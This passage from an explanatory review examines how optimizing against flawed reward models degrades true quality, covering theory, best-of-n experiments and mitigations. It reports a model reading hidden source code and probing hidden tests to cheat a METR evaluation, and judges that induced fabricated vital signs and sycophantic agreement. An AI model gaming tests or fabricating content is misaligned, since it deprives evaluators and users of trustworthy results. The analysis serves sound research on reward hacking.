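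Kwa and colleagues state this theorem for light tails in general, but an exponential error is an exception. As β falls toward the SD of the error, the average error goes to infinity, while the average of a normally distributed goal rises by only 1/ε SD, where ε is the SD of the error divided by the SD of the goal. Below that point, no best distribution exists. The average goal also levels off at this value under selection on the proxy. The other two theorems are the earlier results on selection above a threshold, and they also require independence.

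Light tails do not help much if the error depends on the goal in the wrong way. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is normal with an SD of 1. The error is zero for any output whose goal value is more than 1 SD from average, and normal with an SD of 2 for the rest. It averages zero at every value of the goal. But a very high proxy score nearly always belongs to a mediocre output with a large error, because equally high goal values are much rarer. The average goal among such outputs approaches 1 SD instead of rising without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre outputs, those with higher goal values need less error and so are more likely to pass.)

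### The tails of real reward models

To find out which theorems might apply in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that two open reward models gave to large samples of text. One was a small model based on Pythia 1.4B, the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that models read and write). Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

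Ordinary sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with the highest possible reward from Starling. The best one they found scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but Llama's chance of writing it was around e^(−1340). A model that wrote this sequence 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only 0.026. With the same divergence, a model could instead produce only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs, which would raise the average reward far more. The first theorem requires extreme rewards that are not too improbable, and this result is the opposite.

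The measurements are decent evidence that these two reward models don't have heavy tails in the range the researchers could check, but they don't rule out heavy tails further out. If one text in 100,000 had an abnormal reward, a sample of 16,000 would miss all such texts about 85 percent of the time, and the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The researchers also didn't measure the error separately from the total reward. A light-tailed total makes a light-tailed error likely, but it doesn't show that the error is independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error isn't independent, because earlier experiments found that true quality falls under heavy optimization.

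### Three methods and two flawed proxies

Wahi's paper includes an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model has five possible outputs, and two proxies each misjudge some of them.

| Output | Original probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
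| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs, while proxy B overrates the most common one. Without any optimization, the average true value is 0.31.

Wahi compares three ways to optimize. Flexible optimization, which stands in for training, multiplies each probability by e^(λ × proxy), with λ up to 20. Best-of-n uses up to 4,096 draws. Bounded conditioning, which stands in for changing the model's instructions, can shift probability only along one fixed scale, where outputs a to e have the values −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2. It multiplies each probability by e^(t × value), with t between −2 and 2. The table gives the average true values that follow from these inputs.

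| Method | Proxy A, best result | Proxy A, strongest setting | Proxy B, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible optimization | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Bounded conditioning | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, best-of-n does best at n = 8, where it usually returns output c. By n = 100, the average true value is 0.29, slightly lower than with no selection, and with thousands of draws it almost always returns e. Under flexible optimization, the average true value also peaks and then declines. At its strongest setting, flexible optimization produces e a third of the time, up from one time in 200. Selection ends up worse here only because 4,096 draws optimize more strongly than λ = 20 does. Bounded conditioning avoids most of the decline because it can't concentrate entirely on e.

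With proxy B, all three methods do harm from the start, and bounded conditioning does not prevent this because the overrated output is already common. Bounded conditioning does far more damage with proxy B than with proxy A, even though it changes the model less, with a KL divergence of 0.44 nats compared with 1.22 nats.

Wahi shows that when the proxy's largest and smallest errors differ by w, a KL divergence of d can change its average overestimate by at most w√(d/2). For bounded conditioning with proxy B, this limit is 0.44 and the actual change is 0.39. Heavy-tailed errors have no fixed range, so the bound doesn't contradict Kwa and colleagues.

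Across the original outputs, proxy B has a correlation of about −0.43 with the true value, so a routine check should reveal a problem. Proxy A has a correlation of 0.93, but strong enough optimization still ends with output e. Proxy A's worst errors are on outputs too rare to affect the correlation much.

The example is artificial, and real prompts don't shift probabilities along a single scale. But Wahi also reports that in a working system, an automatic change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23 to 80 percent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at its real task, identifying defects.

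### How cheating broke a benchmark

In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a case in which a model's behavior made a measure nearly useless (METR, 2026). METR was trying to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and on another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

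The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The highest figure is also far outside the range the tasks can measure, since only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Even the usual rule could underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly or overestimate one whose cheating goes undetected.

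This problem differs from random error because a second test would probably expose a lucky guess, but a model that has found a way to read the answers can do so every time. As in extremal Goodhart, a pass no longer means what it did before. Testers therefore need to close the loophole or inspect how the model got its result.

The case is weaker evidence about what optimization does. METR didn't trace the cheating to a particular part of the model's training, and it noted that the prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect how often models cheat. Nor did it conclude that the model was extraordinarily capable. Other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that its abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. (OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

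### What the analogy with top scorers needs

Regressional Goodhart is the part of the analogy that carries over best. Selecting or training for a higher M = G + ξ will usually raise the error ξ along with the goal G, but only if the error varies between outputs. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount and so still ranks them all correctly.

The argument from head counts applies less well to optimization. In Lewis's model, the richest person tends to come from around +3 SD in intelligence because so few people are at +4 SD. Training can change how many outputs there are at each level, so the original counts, and any correlation calculated from them, may be of little use for predicting where training ends up. Similarly, if developers work out before training how far to shrink a model's scores to adjust for the winner's curse, that correction may be much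 too small afterwards.

This alone doesn't show that strong optimization will usually be harmful. Maier and colleagues argue that a gap between what developers want and what a model does is inevitable, because no written objective fully captures developers' intentions and no training process satisfies its objective exactly. That seems right, but the fourth theorem shows that some gaps are harmless. They reply that without a mathematical description of the gap, nobody can tell whether it is harmless or dangerous, or know in advance where further optimization will start to do harm. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimization.

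This is a reasonable argument for caution, though developers may not need to know the turning point in advance. Between n = 8 and n = 100 in Wahi's example, the average score on proxy A rises from 0.78 to 0.95 while the true value falls from 0.68 to 0.29. The proxy score doesn't reveal this decline, but someone who independently checked a few dozen outputs would probably notice it. Such checks fail if the checkers also overrate the outputs, or if the harm becomes irreversible before anyone checks. Maier and colleagues worry most about irreversible harm, but their argument for it also assumes that the AI system acts as an agent and that resisting human control helps it score well.

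## What tests on AI reward models show

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how well the intended goal is met as optimization against a reward model gets stronger. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgments. They then optimized a language model against each of these proxies, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n with n up to 60,000.

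The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score under best-of-n closely followed

d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, gave better results.

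The normal model accounts for the first part of the best-of-n formula. The winner's average goal in that model is ρm, where m is the expected maximum. Because m is about 1.3 times d for any n between ten and a million, the goal rises in nearly a straight line with d. The fall comes entirely from the βd term, which the normal model lacks, and it is slow. If the true reward peaks at n = 100, then under the formula it returns to its starting level only at about n = 5 million.

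These formulas describe the curves but don't explain why they bend. The gold model is also a stand-in for people, and any mistake it shares with the proxies would go unnoticed. Newer studies mostly use math and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers. They trace the bend to the highest-scoring outputs.

### Best-of-n as an average over ranks

Suppose we rank every output a model might give to a prompt by its proxy score, and let Q(u) be the average true reward at percentile u. The winner's percentile has the same density as in the KL formula for best-of-n, nu^(n−1), so the average true reward is

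V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this identity, which it credits to earlier work. At n = 1, every percentile has the same weight. As n grows, the weight moves toward the top, and at n = 64 nearly half of it is on the top 1 percent of outputs.

An invented example shows how much a small defect at the top of a reward model's ranking can matter. Outputs in the lower half of the ranking are right 30 percent of the time, and those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are right 70 percent of the time. The top 1 percent score highly because of a flaw in the reward model and are right only 20 percent of the time. A single output is right about half the time. Choosing the highest-ranked of 6 outputs raises this to 66 percent, but choosing from 64 gives 46 percent and choosing from 256 gives only 24 percent.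 If the top 1 percent were also right 70 percent of the time, the average accuracy of a single output would be only half a percentage point higher, so that average would hardly reveal the flaw.

The identity depends only on ranks, so stretching or squeezing the scores changes nothing as long as their order stays the same. It also limits the shapes that V can have. The gain from drawing one more output is

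V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

Here uⁿ is the chance that the first n outputs all fall below percentile u, and 1 − u is the chance that the next one falls above it. An extra output matters only if it beats the current winner, and its effect is then the difference in Q between the two. The product uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of going from 99 outputs to 100 depends mostly on how Q changes around the 99th percentile.

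Gui and colleagues prove that V can't have more turns than Q. If true reward always rises with rank, generating more outputs never lowers the average true reward. If true reward rises to a single peak and then falls, V does the same. A developer who knows this can stop at the first n where another output no longer helps.

### What the error does to the top ranks

When the true reward V is bounded and independent of the error, best-of-n follows the same pattern as selection above a threshold. As n grows, V keeps rising toward its best possible value if the errors are normal, levels off if they are Laplace (with an exponential tail on both sides), and eventually returns to its average if they are heavy-tailed.

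The plateau is easy to calculate when each output is either right, with a reward of 1, or wrong, with a reward of 0. If the Laplace error has scale b, a high score multiplies the odds that an output is right by at most e^(1/b). With b = 1 and half of all outputs right, best-of-n picks a right output at most 73 percent of the time, however large n is.

Normal errors are safe only if they are about equally large for good and bad outputs. Gui and colleagues show that if the error is normal but its SD depends on the true reward, the highest scores come from whichever reward level has the largest errors. If that level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than choosing at random. The SD matters more than the true reward at very high scores because a difference in SD changes the log-likelihood of a score s in proportion to s², while a difference in true reward changes it only in proportion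 to s.

To check these predictions, Gui and colleagues simulated 162 combinations of three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of error and six correlations from 0.5 to 0.95. Each combination had 20,000 sets of candidates, with n up to 512.

| Distribution of true reward | V rises, then clearly falls | V highest at n = 512 | Plateau or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Right or wrong, equally likely | 28 | 7 | 19 |
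| Normal | 17 | 31 | 6 |

With the uniform distribution, all 24 declines came from Student t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. Normal and Laplace errors produced none, and neither did Student t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, although the latter are heavy-tailed and V must eventually return to the average. Their tail is so close to a normal one that the decline starts somewhere beyond n = 512. A correct theorem about the limit can therefore be a poor guide to what happens at the values of n used in practice.

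Gui and colleagues conclude that the error's tail determines whether V can fall and the correlation determines where it peaks, but the tail also affects where it peaks. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak moves from n = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to n = 32 at 0.95. At the same correlation of 0.95 but with 6 degrees of freedom, the peak is at n = 128. In a separate calculation at low correlations, tripling the size of the error hardly moved the peak.

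Twelve further combinations had normal errors whose SD depended on the true reward. When the worst outputs had the largest errors, V fell in four cases out of six. At a correlation of 0.5, V peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 1.94 SD of true reward, to well below random choice. These are strong assumptions, since the SD of the error was about seven times as large for the worst outputs as for the best. The simulations are also better evidence for the mathematics than for the behaviour of real reward models, whose errors may not resemble any of the nine kinds.

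### The tails of right and wrong answers

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) leave out the error and compare the scores of right and wrong answers directly. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong answer. Going from n = 1 to n = 2 improves accuracy if a random right answer usually outscores a random wrong one. At large n, accuracy depends on which group's scores have the stronger upper tail.

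| A right answer usually outscores a wrong one | Stronger upper tail | Typical accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right answers | Rises throughout |
| No | Right answers | Falls, then rises |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls |
| No | Wrong answers | Falls throughout |

If both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the larger SD is more common at high enough scores, whatever the averages are. Suppose half of all answers are right, with scores that average 1 and have an SD of 1, while wrong answers average 0 with an SD of 1.5. If the highest-scoring of n answers is chosen, a numerical calculation gives an accuracy of 50 percent at n = 1, a peak of about 65 percent at n = 5, 50 percent again at about n = 64 and 21 percent at n = 1,000. Right and wrong answers are equally common among those scoring above 3, but 93 percent of answers scoring above 5 are wrong.

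Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in SDs)²)].

In the example, n* is 7.4, close to the true peak. But n* is meant to be the point where the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one, and that doesn't happen until n is around 60. The derivation uses √(2 ln n) for the expected maximum, which is too high at small n, and this error happens to move the estimate toward the peak. The formula is also very sensitive to the SDs. If the wrong answers' SD were 1.25 instead of 1.5, n* would be about 3,000.

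In both papers, accuracy at the top depends on how common right answers are, compared with wrong ones, at each high score. The papers differ on how often neither group comes to dominate the highest scores. Yano and colleagues expect this to be very rare, because with normally distributed scores it requires both groups to have exactly the same distribution. But when the error is heavy-tailed and independent of correctness, it is the usual result, because accuracy returns to the share of right answers in the population.

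Even when right answers have the stronger tail, sampling more answers reduces failures slowly if the reward model is imperfect. If 30 percent of answers are right, a perfect checker choosing from 20 answers fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, and its failure rate falls exponentially as the number of answers, n, grows. Yano and colleagues find that with an imperfect reward model and normally distributed scores, the failure rate falls only roughly as a power of n.

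### Failures in real reward models

In a test on real outputs, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and to each of 1,319 easier problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Accuracy clearly fell in only one of the 16 combinations of problem set, reward model and scoring method. When Tulu-3 8B scored the MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256 (95 percent interval of 3 to 9 points).

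Two further experiments suggest that the missing question did not cause the decline. The researchers replaced each question with the words "[Question omitted]" in one and paired each answer with the wrong question in the other, and neither produced a clear decline. In the version that failed, the answer had also moved to where the user's message normally goes, which may have made the reward model's scores less reliable. None of the reward models showed a clear decline when given questions and answers in the usual format, so this failure is weak evidence about normal use.

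Gui and colleagues also analyzed public data with 32 outputs per prompt, generated by four language models released in 2024. Thirteen reward models scored the outputs on five tasks, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task. In six of these, the top-scoring eighth of outputs was right less often than average. All six were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. The wrong programs near the top tended to look polished, as they were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include documentation.

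| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | 1 | 16.5 points |

Rank accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks right outputs above wrong ones, and guessing scores 0.5. Four of the six models do worse than guessing, and for exactly those four the best n is 1, as the rule from Yano and colleagues predicts. These reward models were bad at judging this code at every level, so their failures are not really cases of the tails coming apart, and an ordinary accuracy check would have caught them. Only Eurus-7B met the researchers' strict definition of a rise followed by a fall.

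The results also depended on which language model wrote the code. The Llama 3 8B programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average, while the Claude 3 Haiku programs it scored highest were correct 13 points less often. A reward model that passes a test on one language model's outputs could still fail on another's.

Yano and colleagues report more worrying results from six reward models and 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers usually had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more widely spread scores, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall. They take this as evidence that such declines may be frequent. Their results don't necessarily conflict with those of Gui and colleagues, who used much smaller pools and averaged over all the problems in a task, so gains on some problems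 could hide declines on others. A larger spread is also only indirect evidence of a decline. It implies an eventual decline if the scores are normally distributed far into the tail, where even 10,000 answers provide few cases.

### What a pool of outputs can't reveal

Suppose one output in 10,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right answer. Because of the n-fold limit, this flaw can lower the accuracy of best-of-256 by at most about 2.5 percentage points. With 100,000 draws, however, such an output is almost certain to appear and be selected. A test that stops at n = 256 could therefore show accuracy rising throughout without revealing the flaw.

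Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, for any curve of V up to the size of the pool, another curve matches it as closely as we like over that range and then returns to the average. So no statistic calculated from a finite pool can rule out a later decline.

Using more prompts helps only partly. Five hundred pools of 256 contain 128,000 outputs, which would include about 13 cases of a flaw that occurs once in 10,000. Someone who reads the highest-scoring wrong outputs may well notice the flaw if it is the same on every prompt, but may see no pattern if it takes a different form on each. Pools of 10,000 can reveal rarer flaws but can still miss some that are rarer still.

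This matters most for training, which can make a one-in-a-million output common. Good results from best-of-256 sampling are evidence that a reward model works for that use, but much weaker evidence that it would be safe to train against.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to use fewer outputs. Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each task in half and checked, on one half, whether the top-scoring eighth of outputs was right less often than average. If it was, they limited n, the number of outputs per prompt, to the value that worked best on that half, then tested that limit on the other half. Compared with always using n = 32, this raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in the six bad ones. Choosing randomly among all 32 outputs, with higher-ranked outputs more likely to be chosen, did about as well.

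The method needs correct labels for roughly 8,000 outputs per task, which are easy to get for programs that a computer can test and very hard to get for essays. For four of the six reward models the best n was 1, so most of the gain came from not using those models at all. Ordinary rank accuracy was almost as good as the new statistic at predicting where a limit would help, and the difference could easily be chance.

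Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. After each new output, the rule fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher average belongs to the right answers. Sampling stops if the other curve is wider and the number of outputs, n, has passed the estimated turning point n*, but never before 32 outputs. They report results for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model for which declines in accuracy were especially common. On problems where accuracy declined, the rule beat plain best-of-n and used far fewer outputs, but on the rest it did not improve accuracy. The assumption about the curves failed on about 11 percent of the problems, where the wrong answers had the higher average score.

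Best-of-Tails, a method by Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), also works from scores alone. It estimates from the highest scores how heavy the distribution's tail is. With a light tail it selects almost as aggressively as best-of-n, and with a heavy tail it selects more cautiously. It needs no labels, but the tail of all the scores together doesn't show whether right or wrong answers produce it. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-n can keep improving under a heavy tail if right answers dominate it, and caution would then waste good outputs. Gui and colleagues found that a different measure, based only on the spread of high scores, predicted failures poorly. They could not compare Best-of-Tails with their own method because the public data lacked the normalized scores it requires.

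### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Reward models are most reliable on outputs like those they learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore subtract a penalty from the score of any output that looks unusual. They train a small network on typical outputs to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. It predicts well for familiar outputs and badly for strange ones, so its error is a measure of strangeness. The selection score is

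proxy score − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They trained the network only on GSM8K and tested it on three benchmarks, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generating the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone, best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | With penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
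| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

At n = 512 the penalty helps on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or about 13 percent. Yu and colleagues report 15.5 percent because they compare the combined method at its best n with the reward model at n = 512.

On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the combined method at n = 512 did worse than the plain reward model at its best n, so stopping early would have worked better if the best n had been known in advance. On both benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking output did better still. This suggests that the reward model was poor on problems unlike those it was trained on, and the penalty might help a good reward model less.

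The penalty adds little computing work. It takes about as much as the scoring itself, can run at the same time, and needs prompts but no labels. A more serious drawback is that it lowers the rank of unusual outputs, and some of those are good. In one example, a wordy wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first out of 1,000 on the reward model's score and 996th after the penalty. An original, correct solution could drop in the same way, but this would rarely show up on these benchmarks, where most right answers look alike.

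### Choosing which outputs to label

Developers often try to repair a reward model before optimizing against it. They collect expert labels on a sample of the original model's outputs and adjust the reward model to match. If the reward model's worst mistakes are on rare outputs, the sample will probably miss them, for the same reason that a small pool does.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose labeling the outputs that training is likely to make common. For each output, they take the highest probability that training could give it under any reward function close to the current judge. They then sample outputs in proportion to these probabilities, a distribution they call the envelope. In practice, they train a model against the flawed judge, draw outputs from it, and keep the less probable ones more often.

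One test used a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge that scored the notes rewarded completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. Another AI model rewrote the judge's instructions using eight labeled notes, and the researchers then trained the note-writing model with the revised judge.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
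|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, labels on ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, labels on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope prevented nearly all of the damage with the same number of labels. Training still raised the quality score by only 0.007, so in this experiment the method made optimization safe but not very useful. The quality scores came from GPT-5.6 Terra rather than physicians, so any mistakes it shares with the judge would not show up.

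In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time at first and 37.7 percent after optimization against the judge. The error rate was still above 33 percent with 256 labels on ordinary outputs, but it was 2.1 percent with 256 labels on envelope outputs. Labeling every possible answer took more than 14,000 ordinary draws but only about 450 from the envelope. That ratio of about 31 matches the theoretical prediction, which is one divided by the original share of wrong answers. The experiment was much easier than real training because the researchers allowed only two answers per question and calculated the effect of training exactly.

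The main drawback is that developers must do an extra training run against a judge they already suspect is flawed, and draw outputs that they then reject. The method also assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which Dandapanthula and colleagues admit is usually impossible to verify. And it can raise an output's share of the sample only by a limited factor, so if the first training run never finds an exploit, the experts probably won't see it either, and a longer or stronger run might still find it later.
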